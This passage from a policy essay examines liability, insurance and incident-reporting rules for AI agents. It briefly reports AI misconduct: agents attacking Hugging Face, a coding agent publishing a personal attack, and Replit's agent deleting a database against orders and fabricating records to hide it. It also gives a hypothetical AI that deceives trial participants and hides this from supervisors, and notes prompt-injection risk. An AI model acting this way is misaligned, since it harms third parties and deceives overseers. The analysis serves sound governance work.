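The agent's maker is often only one of several companies involved. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is in the United States and bought its agent from a software company, which had built it on another company's AI model. A technician gives the agent its instructions, and it deletes 400 patients' scans. Repeating the scans costs the hospital $600 each, or $240,000 in all (the figures here are invented). One patient's cancer also goes unnoticed for months because the doctors have no earlier scan to compare with, and a jury values that harm at $1 million.

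The patient could sue the technician, who probably could not pay. But an employer is generally liable for mistakes its staff make at work, so the hospital is the better defendant. It gave the agent permission to delete files and kept no backup. The exclusive remedy rule, which shielded Ford from Williams's family, does not protect the hospital from a patient's lawsuit. In California, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

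The patient could also sue the software company for selling a defective product. The economic loss rule would not apply, because the patient suffered a physical injury. The obvious safer design would be an agent that, before deleting files, asked for confirmation or moved them to a folder for 30 days. The software company would reply that the hospital should have kept backups.

The model's developer would be harder to sue successfully, because it did not give the agent access to the files or decide how the agent would delete them. The patient would have to show that something was wrong with the model itself, for example that it often ignored instructions to keep certain files. Running the same agent on different models could test this.

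Suppose the jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the hospital, 30 percent on the software company and 10 percent on the developer. If each pays its share, they owe the patient $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000. But the hospital may have expressly promised in its contract to repay the software company's damages, in which case it would pay $900,000 in total. The Michigan courts said Litton had failed to get this kind of promise from Ford.

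The hospital would also have trouble recovering the $240,000 for new scans. This loss is financial, so the hospital would probably have to rely on its contract, which might limit the software company's liability to a year's fees, say $40,000.

| | Share of the patient's $1 million | Share of the $240,000 for new scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $900,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Software company | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
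| Model developer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The hospital pays 89 percent of the total, so it has a strong reason to keep backups, but it cannot add a confirmation step to the agent. The software company could add one but pays only $40,000. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms or demand a safer agent before buying, as General Motors could with robots. A small clinic would probably have to accept the standard contract.

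In the EU, the patient could claim compensation from the software company without proving that it was careless. The directive would not cover the hospital's cost of replacing the scans, because the hospital used them for work.

### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Responsibility can be divided according to who controls each system. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, the services that run models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. In the hospital example, the hospital would be responsible for its backups and the software company for the agent's ability to delete files. But when an agent attacks an outsider, a developer could blame the outsider's weak security, because the outsider also controls a system. California rejects that argument in its complaint, saying that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI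 companies' unsafe experiments.

Strict liability would avoid much of this argument by making the developer pay whether or not it was careless. Kahn compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner is liable for any injury the animal causes. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI like other "ultrahazardous" activities, because no precaution can remove all the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. According to Stanciuc, Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

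Courts normally reserve the ultrahazardous doctrine for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Testing hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards could qualify, but using an agent to answer a shop's email hardly would. The doctrine also traditionally covers only physical harm, so it would do little for most victims of agents unless courts or legislators extended it to financial losses.

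Kahn also objects that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source AI. The second concern is serious, because a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot see what people do with it or take it back. But nobody else may be able to pay for the harm, which is a reason to hold the developer liable. Kahn warns too that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every mistake a law firm made with its agent might prefer to sell the legal service itself and control how the agent worked.

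Yao would make liability depend on what the user had authorised. If a person directs every step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, the court should look at who controlled the step that caused the harm, much as it would with an independent contractor. If the agent departs from what the user approved, responsibility shifts towards the developer. Liability for the Davos sponsorship would therefore depend mainly on whether the agent had ever asked Heyneman to approve the payment.

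This approach gives developers a reason to build in confirmation steps and keep good logs. It is less helpful when instructions are vague, and Yao acknowledges that ordinary language about authorisation can support either conclusion. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. The agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts without reviewing them. The operator authorised the blogging but not the attack, and could have prevented the attack by reading the post before it was published.

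Mukherjee and Chang worry that an agent's independence could protect everyone involved from liability. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can point to the agent's many lawful uses. They propose that courts examine how the agent works and treat its pursuit of goals as evidence of human intent, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care its makers took.

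The safety features are the most convincing of these, because people chose them. An agent's goals are weaker evidence of what anyone intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked at it for days, although OpenAI maintains that nobody told them to target the company.

Under any of these proposals except strict liability, a court still has to decide what a careful developer would have done. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that courts face more uncertainty in deciding who is liable when there are no agreed safety standards. Helen Payne, by contrast, could compare ABB's robot with the robot industry's standard.

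## Harms that damages cannot cover

Robert Williams's family knew that a machine had killed him and who had made it. The manufacturer, Litton, could afford to pay and survived the verdict. The accident killed one man in one plant, so other manufacturers could learn from it before anything worse happened.

Damages deter a company best when people notice the harm and can trace it to the company, the company can pay, and small cases come before large ones. With AI agents, any of these conditions could fail. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, counted inability to pay and the chance of escaping a suit among the main reasons to prefer safety rules to liability. The others were that regulators sometimes know more about a risk than the companies that create it, and that one system may cost less to run.

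### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A company with $30,000, for example, would lose no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one.

Suppose a company is worth W and could cause a disaster costing ten times as much. If x is its spending on safety and p(x) is the chance of disaster at that level of spending, the total cost to everyone is:

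x + p(x) × 10W

But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is only:

x + p(x) × W

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company is worth $1 billion and the disaster would cost $10 billion. The chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, and each safety measure halves that chance and costs $7 million a year.

| Measure | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm prevented | Expected damages the company saves |
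|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% to 1% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Second | 1% to 0.5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Third | 0.5% to 0.25% | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Fourth | 0.25% to 0.125% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Fifth | 0.125% to 0.0625% | $6.25 million | $0.6 million |

The first four measures each prevent more than $7 million in expected harm, so they are worth their price. But only the first saves the company more than it costs, so the company takes only that one. This leaves the disaster eight times as likely as it would be with all four.

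Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the company is worth $3 billion and a court would count all four measures as reasonable care. Under strict liability, its cheapest choice is three measures, which cost $21 million and leave $7.5 million in expected damages, or $28.5 million in all. Under negligence, it can take all four for $28 million and owe nothing even if the disaster happens. But this advantage depends on the court knowing what counts as reasonable care, which is hard to define for an AI agent.

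The largest AI developers may be able to pay very large damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Judging by their finances in mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while many AI startups would probably go bankrupt. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had expected inability to pay to be the main problem, but he concluded that the race for market share and overconfidence mattered at least as much. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

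However, harm can exceed the $20 billion limit on insurance. The 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout also acknowledged strong evidence from environmental cases that companies take less care when they could not pay for the damage they might cause.

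### The same mistake in many places

A robot with a design fault usually hurts one worker at a time, so its maker has a chance to fix it after the first injury. Many copies of an AI model can make the same mistake on the same day. In the earlier example, an agent that deleted a hospital's scans caused $1.24 million in losses. If a faulty update led the same agent to do this at 5,000 hospitals overnight, with the same loss at each, the total would be $6.2 billion. The developer could then withdraw the update everywhere, but it would have had no earlier lawsuit from which to learn of the danger.

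Courts may also be reluctant to award the full amount. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. In one of their examples, a model that its developer never released writes a computer worm during a safety test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines.

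### When there is nobody to sue

OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents, which it was running itself, had attacked Hugging Face. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the developer has no logs to search. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen with an AI system's help. She may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

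Untraceable harm weakens deterrence in the same way as an inability to pay. If victims could trace only one disaster in ten to the $1 billion company in the table, the first safety measure would reduce its expected damages by just $1 million, so the company would not take any of the measures.

A developer whose model is identified can still argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts call the criminal's act an intervening cause, and it usually protects the developer only if the developer could not have foreseen it. That is hard to argue after the industry's public warnings about misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues noted that some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought such suits would be bad for society or too hard to manage. States have disagreed about gun makers' liability and could disagree about AI developers'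 liability too.

Freely downloadable models make it harder still to find a defendant. Someone can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version anonymously, and the original developer may be in a country that does not enforce American judgments. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil thought a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a biological weapon. He saw no prospect of Meta being held liable if releasing Llama helped Chinese developers catch up and OpenAI, rushing to stay ahead, released a product that hurt someone. Weil concluded that open models may need direct regulation. He also suggested a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but doubted that it was practical.

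Some harm is too scattered or gradual to lead to a lawsuit. If an AI agent cheats a million people out of $5 each, nobody loses enough to hire a lawyer, although the victims might sue together if they noticed. Election interference may do serious damage without injuring anyone or destroying property, which leaves a court with little to compensate.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which no company could pay or no court could collect. Nobody could sue after human extinction, for example. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that their system could have caused such a disaster.

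In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion to the damages, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

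He set out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the risk of disaster is linked to the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

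If the system's deception injured half of the participants (EP = 1) and an ordinary dosing error injured the rest (EP = 0.2), EA would be 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33 million in punitive damages, and each of the others about $6.7 million. The developer would have more reason to prevent deception, which is the more worrying fault.

To estimate N, experts would test whether the system could cause particular disasters and how likely it was to do so. The jury would have to use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when deploying the system.

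Current law is an obstacle to punitive awards like the one in Weil's example, which is 200 times the compensation. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that far exceed the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures could change these rules, and that state courts also have the power to do so.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objected that such awards might be unconstitutional, and that accidents closely linked to the risk of disaster might be hard to find. He expected juries' estimates of that risk to vary so much that developers might prefer to spend on lawyers instead of safety. Weil responds to doubts about the estimates by arguing that any policy on AI risk has to estimate the danger, at least implicitly. A jury would also know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it would have seen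 how the system failed.

A harder problem is that small accidents may be rare. Suppose the failed drug trial had only a 10 percent chance of happening. A developer deciding whether to use the system would then expect to pay only $200 million of the $2 billion, far less than the risk it was creating. The formula can correct for this if CT is the harm expected beforehand, which is $1 million instead of $10 million. But the punitive damages then rise to $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. When small accidents are rarer, the damages for each one have to be larger, and the developer is less likely to be able to pay them.

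Weil accepts that his proposal would work poorly if developers expected few small accidents. He also recognises that they might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil also supports strict liability, possibly by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the doctrine Porcaro calls "ultrahazardous". Negligence law requires a company to follow established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems reliably safe. If a developer has to pay for harm no matter how careful it was, it has a reason to look for better methods.

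However, courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a crime committed with a downloaded model. Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would often pay for injuries that victims' own insurance already covers, and that consumers would bear the extra cost through higher prices. Strict liability also doesn't make a company more able to pay damages.

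Compulsory insurance does help with that. If the $1 billion company in the table had to insure against the whole $10 billion loss, a fair premium would be $200 million a year with no safety measures and $12.5 million with the first four, so the company would have good reason to spend the $28 million those measures cost. But this works only if the insurer can check what the company does. If it can't, the premium stays the same however careful the company is, and the company has no financial reason to take even the first measure. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance could then leave a company less careful than if it had no insurance and stood to lose everything it owned.

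Insurance may also restrain overconfident developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that the companies moving fastest would be those that most underestimated the danger. Such a company might ignore the risk of a future lawsuit, but it would have to pay its premium every year.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined compulsory insurance with limited liability for nuclear power since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With the insurance and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more. In return, reactor owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release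 of radiation.

In a $10 billion accident, the insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would pay $100 million. The owner whose reactor failed would pay the public no more than the others, so this part of the scheme gives it little extra reason to be careful. It does give the owners a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and shares good practice. When one utility did not heed its warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

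Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI disasters and near-disasters. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a limit set well above the company's worth, with insurance to match, would make it cover more harm than it does now.

The American nuclear scheme has never faced a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. Its largest set of claims came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They reimbursed lost wages and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Supporters value such prompt, assured payment, while critics call the scheme's limit on liability a subsidy.

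Weil rejects the nuclear liability model for AI. He argues that the law can limit what a nuclear plant's owner pays because regulators know how to make the plant safe. No equivalent rules exist for highly capable AI, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers.

Trout proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The government charged nuclear plants according to their maximum power output, so an owner could not lower its fee by running a plant more safely. Trout's fee would depend on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Because developers would gain by understating the danger, he suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee.

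A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. Riskier companies would pay more, but the proposed measures of risk include computing power and revenue. Much like the nuclear plant owners, a developer might therefore cut its share by shrinking but not by taking more care.

No government could compensate the victims of human extinction either. For that risk, Trout's fee would in effect be a tax, which a developer would pay before anything had gone wrong.

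## Insuring AI agents

Companies pay ordinary insurance premiums before anything has gone wrong, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company until it takes precautions. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope that insurers could make AI agents safer this way, without waiting for a verdict or a new law.

The main obstacle is moral hazard, which Shavell warned about. Insured companies tend to take less care, so insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's checks and demands outweigh this effect.

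### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have helped make new technologies safer before. In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards for electrical equipment and tested products against them. Insurers and retailers came to expect its mark even though no law required it, and building codes later required certified sprinklers and other parts. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues want insurers to do the same for AI agents.

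They also describe how American malpractice insurers shared confidential claims with the anaesthetists' professional society, which used them to develop safer procedures. Anaesthetists who adopted the procedures paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better drugs and equipment may explain part of the fall.

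Insurers have priced rare disasters well with very little data. A 1981 study used nuclear insurance premiums to estimate that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of running a reactor. The government's estimate was once every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer to the real rate.

An insurer covering AI agents could charge less for an agent that asks before deleting files, and warn all its clients when one of them suffers a new kind of failure. It could also insist on the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages outside the company or make important changes inside it. An agent that can do all three might read a malicious web page and follow its instructions to send out customers'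 records.

### What insurers had done by late 2026

Most policies that might pay for an agent's mistakes never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and in March 2026 it made up more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the client cannot be sure the insurer will pay. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that silent wording could lead to disputes over several kinds of claim.

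Many American insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, issued exclusions that took effect in January 2026. They let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and by July state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such exclusions. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, as Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

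The standard exclusion defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it applies equally to a program that drafts advertisements and an agent that moves money. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, thought the industry could handle AI as it had handled earlier new risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly in their main commercial policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

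A few insurers sell new cover for AI, either as an addition to a cyber policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies pay up to $50 million for problems such as false statements, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues describe the new products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and expect the largest users to want 10 to 100 times as much cover.

They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying AI model, because three developers supply more than 80 percent of the business market. Such a policy would pay the hospital in the earlier example if the software company had set up the agent badly. It would not pay if the model itself had ignored an instruction to keep the scans, although the hospital could do least about that failure. To tell which had happened, the insurer might have to run the same instructions on the model without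 the software company's additions.

Insurers can also ask for an audit against a published standard. Trout and colleagues compared four of them, using false statements by AI as one test of how specific they were:

| Standard | Publisher | What it asks for on false statements | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | ISO | Does not mention them; companies define their own checks | Probably every five years |
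| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Recommends safeguards, but offers no certificate | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | General checks on the system's output | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Specific safeguards and a pass in outside tests | Quarterly |

AIUC-1 looks the most useful to an insurer in this comparison, but its publisher employs Trout and two of his co-authors. They disclosed this and acknowledged that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the ISO standard. An insurer should still learn more from a certificate that depends on test results than from one that depends on paperwork. Such a certificate can also give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim if the client has let it lapse.

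### Pricing an agent from records of its work

Experience rating sets premiums from several years of an employer's claims, but an agent may change many times in that period. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) proposed pricing an agent's insurance from logs of its completed jobs.

The method sorts each action in a log into a type, such as reading, deleting or making a payment. It scores how hard the action is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the job it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It multiplies the other scores by the first, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. The score for the whole job combines the average action with the riskiest ones, and a simple formula turns that score into the chance of a claim.

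The insurer's expected payout for one job is:

L = p × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is how far the loss can be traced to the agent (from 0 to 1), and r is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer pays), and C is the most the policy will pay. E means the average over all possible losses.

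Take the agent from the earlier example that wrongly deleted files in 12 of 1,000 trials, and suppose that each mistake costs the hospital $240,000. With a deductible of $40,000 and a limit of $500,000, $200,000 of that loss counts. If v is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the expected payout is:

0.012 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $1,728 per job

Asking a person to confirm each deletion reduced the mistakes to 1 in 1,000, which would cut the expected payout to $144. An insurer should therefore want this step if it costs less than $1,584 per job. Xu and colleagues' method makes the same kind of comparison while the agent works, and pauses the agent for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost.

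The premium is the expected payout plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. In a simulation where this charge was high, premiums covered claims and running costs in 79.8 percent of tests, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated jobs for four kinds of customer. A single price for everyone using the same agent was wrong by an average of $17,700 per job, while prices based on the logs were wrong by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per job, and financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. If the low-risk customers left, the insurer would have to raise the price for everyone else.

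In 1,000 logs of real coding jobs, pausing risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent and required reviewing 18.8 percent of the jobs. A panel of AI models had to review 51.3 percent of the jobs to give the same protection.

The researchers tested their prices against losses generated by their own rules, which weakens the pricing result. Experts who audited 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295, but they could not confirm the dollar amounts, which came from scenarios based on public incidents. On 5,000 real coding logs, the risk score picked out the riskier of two jobs about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Xu and colleagues say that the figures are not final insurance rates.

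Their method also requires an agent with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar jobs. An agent that files hospital scans could qualify, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not, because records of ordinary jobs contain nothing like that attack.

### When insurance makes companies safer

An accurately priced insurance policy transfers a loss to the insurer but does not necessarily prevent it. Trout therefore asks what makes companies careless and whether an insurer could correct those causes.

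Besides overconfidence and the race for market share, Trout points to safety research, which one developer pays for and its rivals can copy. A disaster at one developer would also damage its rivals' reputations, so no developer bears all the consequences of its own carelessness. He thinks these problems are worst for disasters that hurt outsiders, whom market forces do little to protect.

An insurer also needs the right conditions to make its clients safer. Applied to the developers of the most advanced AI, Trout's main conditions give a mixed result:

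| Condition | Why it helps | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A few large clients | The insurer can afford to study each one | Yes |
| Clear and strict liability | The insurer gains less from arguing about fault | No |
| Accidents, not crimes | Criminals adapt, and insurance can attract them | Only partly, because people misuse AI |
| A stable risk with good records | The insurer can learn which precautions work | No |
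| A specialist insurer, ideally owned by its clients | It has expertise, and its clients share the savings | Not by default |
| Little competition among insurers | Rivals cannot poach clients that the insurer has made safer | Not by default |

An insurer can save money by reducing either the harm a client causes or the client's legal responsibility for it. For example, a client that destroys evidence of its negligence is harder to sue but no safer. Under negligence law, courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covered every AI developer would want the worst ones to catch up with that practice, but it might not want the practice itself to improve, because developers that didn't keep up would then be easier to sue.

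Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against specific disasters for about $2 billion or more, and would forbid them to use insurers they own. He expects that ordinary insurers won't provide much more than $500 million, so the developers would probably have to set up an insurer together. He thinks requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million would achieve little, because the largest would insure themselves and the other companies' insurers would exclude disasters wherever they could.

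Studies of pollution insurance give this proposal some support. Insurance seems to have made companies more careful about rare disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, it had a weak effect or made companies less careful.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers already cover a technology that changes quickly. In 2025, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, cited these insurers' record to argue that insurance could do only a limited amount for AI safety. As Trout reports their argument, cyber insurers have trouble judging each client's security, so they base premiums largely on features such as size and industry. A company that improves its defences may therefore pay as much as a careless company of the same size.

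For years, insurers kept their data on cyber losses to themselves, hoping to price more accurately than their rivals. Several large ones began to pool data only in 2021. Insurers also relied on annual questionnaires, which clients often answered incorrectly and which soon went out of date. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, claims jumped and insurers raised their prices sharply. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the damage by insisting earlier on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout's earlier article put more weight on companies' sudden move to remote work during the pandemic.

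Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about clients' security. This reduced the clients' liability but made further harm more likely. Kenneth Abraham, another law professor, and Schwarcz had earlier pointed out that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

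Trout and colleagues, however, cite two findings as evidence that good insurers reduce losses. Large cyber insurers differ in the share of premiums they pay out in claims, and the gap between the best and worst quarter of these insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points between 2019 and 2020. In a German survey, cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. But the best insurers may have chosen safer clients, and careful companies may have been more likely to buy insurance.

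Cyber insurers have also coped with large attacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Property policies probably absorbed much of the cost, and cyber policies contain many exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Cyber insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured business's losses from an average breach.

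Correlated losses could be harder to manage with AI because so many agents depend on the same few models. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has 10,000 clients whose agents cause losses of $5,000 per client in a normal year. In one year out of 100, a faulty update raises this to $500,000 per client. A fair premium would be about $10,000 per client, which brings in $100 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer would owe $5 billion. Insuring more clients would not help, because the same update would affect them too.

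### Which AI harms resemble factory accidents

An insurance inspector who visited the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984 could have seen the 32-inch gap in the rails without knowing anything about the robot's software, and the gap would still have been there on the next visit. Trout and colleagues credit insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, though machinery also improved in those years. Insurers could learn from the many cut hands and crushed fingers in factories, but they had far fewer deaths from robot arms to learn from.

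The AI harms most like ordinary factory injuries are small, repeated mistakes by agents with narrow jobs. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide what it had done. An insurer can test for such mistakes, see them in the logs and compare them across clients. But its inspection may be out of date once the agent is updated, and the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

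A missed cancer or a suicide after conversations with a chatbot is more like a robot death. The harm is severe and the family may sue, but an insurer sees few similar cases. These cases may matter more as agents take on more serious work. Trout's company estimated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and think the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

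Criminal misuse of AI agents has no close equivalent in the robot cell, because a robot does not look for ways around its fence to help a criminal. Failures that spread from one company's agents to another's also have no close equivalent there, since an inspector who checks each company separately could miss the danger. Harm that nobody can trace, or that costs each victim only a few dollars, may never produce a claim, in which case a liability insurer would have no financial reason to prevent it.

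Insurers can therefore measure small, frequent mistakes best, but Trout thinks developers most need outside pressure to prevent disasters. He accepts that insurers will struggle to judge how careful each developer is, but argues that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its AI, would discourage the company from expanding too fast. Such a premium would still give developers no reason to build safer agents.

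## Incident investigation and technical standards for AI agents

In the 1980s, engineers could learn how to build safer robots from NIOSH's investigation of the die-casting death and from R15.06, the industry's own standard. AI agents have only partial counterparts to these. Engineers cannot learn how to build a safer agent from an insurance premium based on how widely a company deploys its AI.

### Who has to report an incident

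NIOSH heard about the 1984 death because a coroner volunteered a report. For AI, lawmakers have begun to put this duty on the developer.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and some medical devices, to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of a serious incident quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider investigates its own system, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

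This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). One postponed rule requires companies to keep a system's logs for at least six months. Until that rule applies, a company may have to report an incident without having had to keep the records that would explain it. The duty also applies only when there has been harm, so it does not cover an agent that an attacker has taken over but not yet used to hurt anyone.

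Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not put the agents on the market. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain these reports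 through records requests, although the state will start publishing summaries in 2027.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions. On 10 August a state emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

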